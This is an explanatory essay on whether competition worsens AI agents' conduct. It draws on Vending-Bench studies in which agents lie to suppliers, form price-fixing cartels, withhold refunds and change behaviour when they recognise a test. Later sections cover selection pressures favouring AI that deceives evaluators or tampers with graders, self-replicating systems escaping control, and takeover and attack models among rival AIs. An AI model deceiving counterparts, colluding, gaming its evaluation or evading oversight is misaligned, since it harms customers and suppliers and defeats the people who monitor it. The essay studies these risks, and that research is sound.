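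Li and colleagues, one of whom works at Andon Labs, studied 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 models sent one another in 20 of these simulated years. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a threat, a proposal to fix prices or divide up customers, manipulation, or a false statement of fact. Undercutting a rival or pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum didn't count. A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records.

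By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 16.6%). Every run contained some, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one. When Li and colleagues repeated the work with language models from two other companies, they got 11.5% and 10.4%. The true share could be higher, because in a check against one researcher's labels for 50 emails, the language model caught four of the seven the researcher considered misaligned and wrongly flagged one of the other 43.

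It is harder to say how much of this was dishonest, because about 65% of the misaligned emails were classified that way for false statements of fact. Most of those statements concerned past payments or deliveries. For example, an agent might tell a rival that it had paid for some drinks when it hadn't. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank ledger that the agent could have consulted, and in 73% of cases it had looked at the ledger within the previous simulated day. These claims could have been lies or careless mistakes. Li and colleagues searched summaries of the agents' reasoning and found no confirmed intent to deceive behind any of the 131 false-claim emails they could check this way. They did find intent behind 33 of the 87 other misaligned emails with available reasoning, mostly attempts at collusion. Without the false claims, the rate of misaligned emails falls from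 12.6% to 4.4%.

The summaries leave out much of a model's reasoning, so some deliberate lies may have gone unnoticed. In 69 emails that looked innocent, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misleading the recipient.

However, agents kept 57% of the promises of money or goods they made in the misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in neutral emails.

### When agents misbehaved more

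An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if any of the last five emails from the same rival had been misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The link remained when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, so it doesn't simply reflect agents prone to misalignment writing to each other. This pattern resembles the retaliation that can sustain cooperation in repeated games, but replying with a false claim or a price-fixing proposal does little to discipline anyone.

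The odds of misconduct were also 1.58 times as high for agents with low stock. Such an agent depends on its rivals to sell it goods, so it has more to gain by deceiving them. It may also be too busy to check its facts. This result is weaker than the one about rivals' earlier conduct, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance when either of the other two language models does the sorting. Falling revenue showed no clear link with misconduct, but Li and colleagues could measure it for only 196 emails, too few to rule one out.

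The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year, enough to turn a 20% chance at the start into about 6% at the end. Li and colleagues had expected misconduct to rise, partly because players in a repeated game have less to lose by cheating as the last round approaches. Bankruptcies may have removed some of the worst agents, but they can't explain the whole decline, since individual agents also committed less misconduct over time. Perhaps the agents tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine.

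More capable models, as measured by their profits when running alone, behaved no better or worse than less capable ones, and they didn't single out weaker rivals. That comparison included only twelve models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Lower profits, and a missing comparison

Li and colleagues compared how the same twelve models performed among rivals and alone. Average profit was \$1,447 with rivals and \$3,076 without them. Nine of the twelve earned less in competition, and the largest drops were among the developers' leading models.

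Competition cut these agents' reach by about half. Tool use, the one rough measure of their intensity, hardly changed, at about six times per simulated day in both settings. The agents devoted more of those actions to communication when competing (18.3%, compared with 15.0% alone), partly because a solo agent has no competitors to write to. Lower profit doesn't show that competition made them worse at business or that misconduct cost them money, because sharing customers would reduce each machine's sales even if every agent behaved exactly as it did alone.

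Li and colleagues' study can't show whether competition increased misconduct, because they classified messages between rivals, and an agent without rivals can't send any. Its rate of threats and price-fixing proposals to competitors is zero, whatever its moral limits. A fair comparison would use conduct that is possible in both settings, such as lying to a supplier or refusing a customer a refund.

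### What the models do without rivals

Models with no competitors do lie to suppliers. In Andon Labs' September 2026 report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, three new models (from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI respectively) each ran a vending machine alone six times and then competed with one another in four arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance among rivals | Change |
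|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | \$10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | \$7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | \$8,094 | −12% |

All three models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This test is stricter than the one in Li and colleagues' study, which also counted honest mistakes.

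In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying \$1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier for a price of \$1.00 but failed to get it. It then told another supplier that it was paying \$1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. It also said it had bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower its price from \$2.55 to \$2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler charged \$2.45.

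The agents also misbehaved in other ways when they had no competitors. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments and refused most refund requests.

A solo agent still faces outside pressure because it depends on suppliers and customers and is instructed to make as much money as it can. It got cheaper drinks by lying to a supplier, who had no way to catch the lie without seeing the other supplier's invoices. A single-minded profit maximizer with no moral limits would need no other reason to lie. The examples therefore show that pressure from rivals isn't the only reason models lie. They don't show how often a model lies alone compared with among rivals, so competition might still make lying more or less common.

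Lying also wasn't necessary for high profits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, according to Andon Labs, and its average of \$15,515 was higher than those of all three new models.

### Cartels that some models join and others refuse

An agent with rivals has an opportunity to fix prices that a solo agent lacks. Andon Labs reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games.

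In one of those games, held in July, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran simulated vending machines on a busy street in San Francisco. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), the models paid \$1.50 for a drink and agreed to charge at least \$2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol then charged \$2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

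Suppose three machines sell drinks to 90 people a day, who buy from whichever is cheapest and split evenly if prices are equal. At \$2.15, each machine sells 30 drinks and earns \$19.50. If one machine charges a cent less, it sells all 90 and earns \$57.60. If its rivals match the new price the next day, each machine earns \$19.20. The machine that cut its price first has gained \$38.10 in one day and loses only 30 cents a day afterwards. Matching a price cut is therefore too weak a punishment to hold such a cartel together, unlike the deeper cuts that the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to make.

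Opus 5 matched the \$2.14 price. It also accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, on the grounds that undercutting was competition, not fraud. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for matching its price. Management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did, so only the colluders' distrust of each other protected customers in this game.

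Opus 5.5, released later, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in its arena games, and never took part. It had the same kind of opportunity as Opus 5 but different opponents, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which didn't collude either, so it may have faced less persuasion. Still, thirty refusals suggest that something in the model had changed.

Earlier versions of Claude had also varied a good deal. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as deceptive, Opus 4.8 as an improvement and Fable 5 as a step back. In Li and colleagues' data, the share of a model's emails that were misaligned ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and it varied much more between versions from one developer than between the developers' averages. The setting was much the same for all of these models, so much of the difference in conduct must come from how developers built and trained each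 version.

The new limits were also narrow. Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices but kept lying to suppliers and denying refunds. It earned less than Opus 5 when each ran alone (\$9,235 compared with \$11,182), and its refusal to collude can't explain that gap because there was nobody to collude with.

### Models that recognize the test

A later solo run complicates all of these results. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported in November that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had worked out that it was in Vending-Bench and recalled a paper describing how the simulator sets demand for each product. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It missed wholesale discounts by placing small orders, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. It came twelfth with \$9,628, compared with \$16,484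 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

Recognizing a test can change an agent's conduct as well as its profit. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that offered an improper shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

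If one setting looks more like a test to the agents than the other, a difference in their conduct might have nothing to do with competition. An arena of rivals with invented names might seem more or less artificial than a single vending machine. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals could reflect a real objection to price-fixing or a guess about what the examiners wanted to see.

Developers rarely measure directly how awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic reported signs in 43% of audit transcripts that this awareness had influenced the choices of its Mythos 5.2 model. But the company said little about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

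Tests with real businesses avoid some of this artificiality. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from actual customers. In early December 2026, fifteen of these businesses had made twelve sales in total, and all were losing money. Twelve sales are too few to show much about how competition affects the models' conduct.

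### Whether misconduct spreads between agents

Other agents may also influence an agent's conduct by example. In the vending emails, a rival's earlier misconduct and the agent's own were about equally strong predictors of a misaligned email. Li and colleagues observed these exchanges without controlling them, so they don't claim that one misaligned email caused the next. But they cite research in which unethical behaviour spread among people through exposure. If the same is true of language models, reading other agents' misaligned emails could worsen an agent's conduct even if they weren't competing for customers.

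Comparing one agent alone with four in an arena could be misleading. If the four lied more to their suppliers, the cause might be competition for customers, or one agent might have boasted about its lies and given the others the idea. In the second case, putting the agents in separate markets would not reduce the lying as long as they could still write to each other. Companies that wanted less lying would then do better to limit what their agents see of one another's cheating than to focus on the number of competitors.

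### What a paired test would need

To find out what rivalry does to conduct, researchers would have to run the same version of a model, with the same instructions, in at least four conditions:

| Condition | Customers | Other agents | What the comparison with the row above would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | All of them | None | (starting point) |
| Alone with less trade | Fewer, so that profit matches the level among rivals | None | The effect of earning less |
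| In company | As above | They exchange emails but serve other customers | The effect of others' messages and example |
| Among rivals | Shared | They exchange emails and compete for customers | The effect of rivalry |

The second condition matters because rivals make an agent poorer, and scarcity alone may affect conduct. Agents with little stock sent more misaligned emails in Li and colleagues' study. The New York garages with the least slack also responded most to competition. If an agent with few customers lied to suppliers as often as one with many rivals, giving an agent a subsidy might improve its conduct as much as giving it a monopoly.

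The researchers should count misconduct that is equally possible in all four conditions, such as lies to suppliers, withheld refunds and unpaid goods. They should also divide each count by the number of opportunities, because an agent with rivals might email suppliers more often to find a better price, and so tell more lies without being more inclined to lie. Scripting suppliers and customers to make the same mistakes and complaints in every condition would help keep the opportunities equal. Price-fixing proposals are also worth recording, but separately, since a solo agent can't make them.

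The researchers could separate lies from errors by using Andon Labs' rule, which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it. They would also need to account for models that suspect a test, perhaps by telling half of the agents in each condition that they are in a benchmark. If rivalry seemed to worsen conduct only among the agents that hadn't been told, that effect might also depend on what those agents had guessed.

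Such a test would require many more runs than Andon Labs has published for any one model. Suppose agents lie in 10% of their messages to suppliers when alone and in 15% when they have rivals. If the messages were independent, researchers would need about 680 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one agent's messages tend to resemble each other, because an agent that has lied once may well lie again. With 30 messages from each agent and a correlation of 0.1 between them, researchers would need almost four times as many messages, or about 2,700 from 90 agents in each condition. Agents in the same arena game also influence one another, so the competitive condition would need more agents still.

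At the prices Andon Labs gave in September, 90 solo years would cost about \$9,400 with GPT-6 Sol and \$43,000 with Opus 5.5, which is manageable. The results of Huber and colleagues' 45 experiments on people varied widely, which suggests that a single environment might still give an unrepresentative answer. It would also be useful to vary whether suppliers can check a quoted price with one another. If competition made agents more honest only with suppliers who could check, it would have improved the agents' conduct without giving them any moral limits.

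## Whether selection among AI systems favours selfish ones

One version of Claude joined price-fixing cartels and a later version refused. Developers decide which versions to release, customers decide which ones to pay for, and the successful versions become starting points for new ones. So competition could change which kinds of AI exist even if it never changed how any one model behaves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, argues that this process will probably fill the world with AI systems that have little regard for people.

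The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread faster than others. They therefore meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and among armed forces weakens deliberate choices in favour of safety, so selection decides much of what survives.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the mechanisms that make animals cooperate will not protect people from AI.
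4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents goals along with rules such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options than its rivals and does better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Other companies copy the new rule. Meanwhile, to save money, managers stop checking the agents' work after months or years in which nobody has needed to correct it.

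In his view, reciprocity protects people only while they have something to offer. People cooperate with one another but seldom with ravens, because they gain little from it. Highly capable AI systems might likewise gain little from cooperating with people, though they could still cooperate among themselves.

### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often harming others in the process, whether or not the agent intends this. For an AI system, that information includes its code, its learned parameters and habits that later systems imitate. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is a chatbot so charming that its users would protest its shutdown. An AI that helps similar AIs but not people also counts as selfish.

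A single-minded optimizer need not be selfish. The cement program that values only tonnage is single-minded, but it would melt down its own computers if that produced more cement. The program that values the number of cement works running its own code is both single-minded and selfish. Hendrycks contrasts his account with older stories about a "fanatical optimizer", and doubts that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do well among rivals without such an obsession. If he is right, selection should favour the second cement program over the first.

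Hendrycks's definition of selfish behaviour is so broad that part of the conclusion follows from it. Traits that help a system spread will spread, whatever they are. His examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, which it might do just by working as its owner intended. The disputed claim is that the traits that spread will harm people, and that depends on who selects the systems and what they can observe.

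### How fast selection could work

Few people in this debate deny that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for selection. It is less clear how much selection will have achieved by a given date. Suppose one system in a million has a selfish trait that makes it spread 10% faster per generation than the others. Systems with the trait would take 145 generations to make up half the population. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count one cycle of training and release as a generation, lasting three months to a year. At that pace, 145 generations would take between 36 and 145 years. Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), also finds that natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted line starts out rare.

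Hendrycks expects much shorter generations, since an AI could one day modify its own code thousands of times an hour. But a modified system still has to win customers or computing power before it outnumbers the others, and that takes longer than editing code. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes a faster route, in which systems pass on what they have learned or design and choose their own successors. This would be less like natural selection, because the systems would be planning it.

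### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for selection, but point out that dogs do too. Most breeds are meek because people usually kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems still fit that description because developers decide which ones to build and release. The two philosophers accuse Hendrycks of starting from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

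They do not claim that a domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter account for general readers, argues that even an army wants weapons that obey it, and so has no reason to breed ones that pursue their own survival.

Hendrycks had already answered part of this. People nominally in charge of AI development often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he sees little difference between their choices and natural selection. If one developer selects for harmlessness, another can release a less restrained system that spreads faster. Once businesses depend on a system, withdrawing it may be as impractical as shutting down the internet.

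He supports the claim about competition with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its makers could inspect. Developers later switched to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. The switch shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they gave up a safe product that worked equally well, because rule-based programs could never do most of what language models do. An opaque system also isn't necessarily selfish.

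Boudry and Friederich offer aviation and nuclear power as counterexamples. Both became safer while companies competed, partly because passengers prefer safe airlines and partly because of strict regulation. Aviation is an especially favourable case because crashes kill the airlines' own customers, whereas an AI agent that cheats its owner's suppliers harms people who had no say in buying it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more possible uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand it less well. They reply that breeders produced docile animals without knowing anything about DNA.

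Breeders can select against aggression in dogs because they can see it, but an AI that understands how people test it might behave well only during the test. This objection looks circular to Boudry and Friederich, because a system would already need selfish aims in order to hide them. Their reply works against the worry that an AI will scheme to protect its existing goals, but not against the worry that it will mislead people because misleading answers were rated higher. An AI needs no aims of its own to mislead people in this second way, and evidence from trained models suggests that the tendency could start small and grow over generations.

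### Systems that escape their breeders

Both sides agree that AI systems that copy themselves without supervision could be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, and think that superintelligent systems copying themselves and competing for computing power and money could gravely endanger people. The two philosophers began with very different views. Boudry reports that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other disasters.

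Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry revived the dispute in 2026 with a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep absolute, centralized control over AI reproduction. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the danger was further off than they suggested.

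*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and a limited number of tests may never trigger a rare but catastrophic failure. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and his co-authors acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep finding computers to run on, while people tried to delete them.

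### The model that Cowen asked for

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such an extreme conclusion without a formal model. He wanted a model in which people would at first choose and recommend the AIs that pleased them. They could also set terms for an AI, much as an employer does for a worker, and would stop investing in it if it shirked. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since few employers look for ruthless staff.

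Hendrycks had partly allowed for the first point. His list of traits that help an AI spread starts with being useful, followed by merely appearing useful. If an AI knows more than its users, it can gain by telling them what they already believe.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models selection among AI programs that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. Fitness can fall over time, because a program may design worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself, then almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach.

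Suppose people allot a program up to 10 units of computing power for real ability, and are fooled into giving it up to 3 more for ability it only seems to have. Harris proves that if ability and deception evolve independently, the population approaches 13 units, with both at their maximum. Selection then produces very capable systems that are also very good at fooling their evaluators.

This result assumes that deception always adds to fitness, but evaluators might sometimes catch a deceptive program. If it gets 0 units when caught and 13 otherwise, while an honest program always gets 10, the deceptive program does better on average only if its chance of being caught is below 3 in 13, or about 23%. Even so, selection would favour the kinds of deception that people find hardest to detect.

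Harris suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgment. That would remove the advantage of fooling people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents aimed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao's own model comes closest to what Cowen wanted. It contains many copies of each AI system, and each copy either uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to help people or puts everything into multiplying. In each generation, a failure such as a fault in their shared software hits all the copies at once with probability $p$. People then restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and a selfish one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how well they tell the two apart. Let $k$ be the system's capacity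 to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it.

If people offer repairs but no other reward, selection favours a system whose copies help in this share of cases:

$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+k}{2s-1}.$$

A result below 0 means never, and one above 1 means always. Helping slows growth in normal times, but helpful copies are more likely to survive a failure that might otherwise wipe out the whole line. Selfish copies that people restore by mistake make this protection less valuable, and so does self-repair.

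With a failure in 2% of generations and a cost of 5%, the formula gives:

| How often people judge correctly, $s$ | Self-repair relative to human repair, $k$ | Share of helpful conduct that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 80% | 0 | 7% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
| 100% | 45% | 0% |

Rewards in normal times can do much more. If people give the copies they favour an extra fraction $B$ of normal growth, selection favours helping all the time once $(2s-1)B$ is at least $c$. People who judge correctly 90% of the time need to offer only 6.25% extra, and those who are right 60% of the time need to offer 25%. If they do no better than chance, no reward works. So Cowen's optimism holds in this model as long as people reliably recognize helpful systems and reward them. AI's dependence on people isn't enough to favour helpful systems,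 because selfish ones can depend on people just as much.

Mixing also works as insurance only if the copies act independently, but copies of one model often behave alike. If they all help or all refuse together, mixing doesn't spread the risk. Using the same numbers, with no self-repair or rewards, the system that always helps wins if people judge correctly more than about 92.5% of the time, and the system that never helps wins if they judge correctly less often.

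Nobody has measured $s$, $c$ or $k$ for real AI systems, so the model can't predict which case applies, but it does show what could go wrong. Judging AI systems carefully takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits, people will be tempted to leave the work to others. Severe penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Lo and Zhao also find that selection may favour some helpful conduct, but not enough for people to survive.

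### Whether customers choose flattery

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that regulators and developers influence which systems spread. Benchmarks also influence this. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), models with high benchmark scores are used more and so leave more descendants. But Cowen's argument depends mainly on customers, and the evidence about them is mixed.

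In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and praised bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its manner slightly off.

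Boudry and Friederich could fairly say that a breeder noticed a bad trait and removed it within a week. Hendrycks could answer that the same breeder had produced the trait by following its customers' ratings. Users rewarded flattery when they rated single answers, but the public objected after seeing many such answers side by side. The flattery was blatant enough to become a joke, and a slightly milder version might have kept its good ratings without causing a scandal.

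Another of Hendrycks's examples, from 2023, was that people would form attachments to charming AIs and be outraged at suggestions to destroy them. Something close to this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Users' affection kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI removed it in February 2026, but there was no sign that the model had sought this.

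Customers probably reward honesty more where they can check the answers. A company that buys a coding assistant finds out that the code is faulty when the program crashes. Someone who asks whether they were right in a quarrel with a friend may never learn that the answer was flattery. Under the irrelevance result, a developer that dislikes flattery can keep its customers by charging less, but it can't do this if its chatbot is already free. Competition for users of free chatbots may therefore resemble competition among the New York garages, whose fees the state had fixed.

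### Whether developers keep costly promises

Anthropic is the clearest test of whether a developer can keep a safety commitment that might let rivals get ahead. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals continued.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It added that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

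Hendrycks's argument gives reason to expect this kind of change. Anthropic made a burdensome promise, its rivals didn't match it, and Anthropic withdrew it. Its reasons may be entirely sincere, which is consistent with Hendrycks's claim that competition leaves even well-meaning people with little choice. This was a pressure effect, since no developer had to go out of business for it to happen.

The quarry contest supports a more favourable reading. A works that stopped spending while its rival carried on would get no stone. Promising to stop whatever the rival does is therefore ruinous, but promising to stop if the rival stops could lead to an agreement that benefits both. On this reading, Anthropic gave up a promise that would have been ruinous to keep and can still press for one that everybody keeps. But a conditional promise doesn't constrain the company making it until others accept the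 condition, so outsiders can't yet distinguish it from no promise.

Many critics were unconvinced. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organizers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The Center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The range of signers shows that distrust of the company is widespread, but we can't tell from the signatures whether Anthropic would have kept its promise without rivals.

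Developers sometimes hold models back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to control in internal tests.

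These decisions show that competition doesn't force developers to release everything immediately. They are weaker evidence that developers will accept large losses for safety, because releasing a model that breaks into other people's computers could also be very bad for business. The 2022 delay, which ended once rivals had caught up, probably hurt Anthropic more because it let a rival reach the public first.

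Withholding a model from release also doesn't stop it from influencing later models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff can use an unreleased model to write training code or produce training data, which may pass its tendencies to models that customers do use. In that case the developer's researchers, rather than its customers, select the model. They can examine it more closely than any customer, but they also have the most to gain from a model that speeds up their work.

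## Many competing AI systems compared with one dominant system

Writers on AI disagree about whether people would be safer with one dominant system or many competing ones. If one of the models that developers are holding back drew far enough ahead of the others, competition could no longer restrain it or select against its goals.

The argument for having many competing AI systems is that if one mistreated people, the others would resist it. This protects people only if no system is able to overpower the rest and the systems don't combine against people. Law, or the systems' need for people's cooperation, must also make restraint worthwhile.

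The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add a statistical argument. Suppose each new superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single dominant system would then probably not share them, but about a tenth of the systems in a large population would. People might survive with those systems' help or as junior members of a coalition, as small countries do.

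If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of ten shares them is 65%. But developers tend to use similar training methods, so their systems may go wrong together. If all ten always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10%. One friendly system among ten might also be too weak to help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein only tentatively prefer many systems, because people could die as bystanders in a long war between the systems.

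### Pulling away from rivals

Established companies often try to escape competition, sometimes by buying a future competitor. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied drug companies that bought firms with medicines still in development. The buyers were less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with their own products, especially if they faced little competition. By a conservative estimate, 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions were attempts to stop a rival product.

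Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, but if a new firm entered the market, each would earn 35. Keeping the new firm out is worth 65 to the monopolist, more than the 35 the new firm would earn, so the monopolist can outbid anyone who wants to develop the product. Now suppose two firms already share the market and earn 35 each, and a third would reduce everyone to 20. Buying the newcomer would save either firm only 15, less than the newcomer expects to earn, so neither has a reason to buy it. A single dominant firm can therefore prevent competition from starting, but a market that already has several firms can stay competitive.

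A leading AI system may also extend its lead without buying its competitors. If two systems grow at the same percentage rate, one that starts with twice the computing power of the other will continue to have twice as much. With increasing returns, where larger systems grow faster, that ratio rises. For example, if a system with 100 computers grows by 10% in a year, one with 200 grows by 20%, and the rate keeps rising in proportion to size, they will have about 180 and 822 computers after five years. The leader will then be 4.6 times its rival's size. With diminishing returns, where larger systems grow more slowly, the rival would catch up.

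Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a more direct route, in which the leader attacks. By an attack they mean any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence ready. Suppose the leader needs $A$ days to prepare an attack, the rival needs $D$ days to prepare a defence, and the rival reaches the necessary level of ability $L$ days after the leader. The attack succeeds if

$$A < L + D.$$

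If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, a rival 15 days behind the leader will be ready on day 25 and survive. A rival 25 days behind won't be ready until day 35, which is too late. The leader has the advantage even when attack and defence take equally long, because it starts first.

Attacks on computers may be quicker to prepare than defences when neither side has much time. Suppose a system has 20 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender will have fixed the flaw the attacker found only one time in 20. A defender with the resources to find 19 of the flaws would stop the attack 19 times in 20, so heavier investment on both sides could favour defence.

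Being able to win doesn't mean that the leader will attack. Let $V$ be what victory is worth to it, $F$ the value of a failed attack, $N$ the value of leaving the rival alone, and $p$ the chance of success. Attacking is better if

$$p > \frac{N-F}{V-F}.$$

With values of 100, 50 and 60 for $V$, $F$ and $N$, a 20% chance of success is enough to justify an attack. If the rival is a valuable trading partner that would cut off trade after a failed attack, the values might be 100, 20 and 80, and the leader would need a 75% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will nearly always attack unless failure would leave them much worse off. A single-minded optimizer whose goal always benefits from more resources is a particularly dangerous leader, because controlling everything is worth far more to it than sharing.

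More rivals make an attack less attractive to the leading system. If the leader has a 90% chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 59% with five rivals and 35% with ten. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks. A system that can't tell whether it is the leader has another reason to spend its time on defence. However, ten rivals would restrain the leader little more than one would if they all ran the same vulnerable software, because one attack could disable them all.

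Millidge doubts that any AI developer's lead will last long enough for its system to take over. That depends on how many times the leading system can double its ability before the next one catches up. With a three-month lead, a system that doubles its ability every month is eight times as capable as its rival, while one that doubles every year is only 19% more capable. Millidge points out that training a new model commonly takes three to six months, and he suspects that research has diminishing returns. He therefore leans weakly towards expecting several powerful systems rather than one, although an AI that could improve itself without retraining might change his estimate.

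Even a growing leader may face an alliance of its rivals. Millidge notes that in multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, players usually form an alliance against an empire that is getting too strong. A system with 40% of the world's computing power would be twice as strong as any of three rivals with 20% each, but weaker than all three combined. The alliance has to form in time, though, and its members have to trust one another more than they fear the leader.

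Fear of such an alliance might restrain an AI before any fighting starts. *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a blog post about artificial superintelligences, suggests that these systems may avoid gathering conspicuous amounts of resources for fear of provoking an attack. This would limit their reach without changing their goals. It would also reward systems that hide their resources, which would make them harder for people to monitor.

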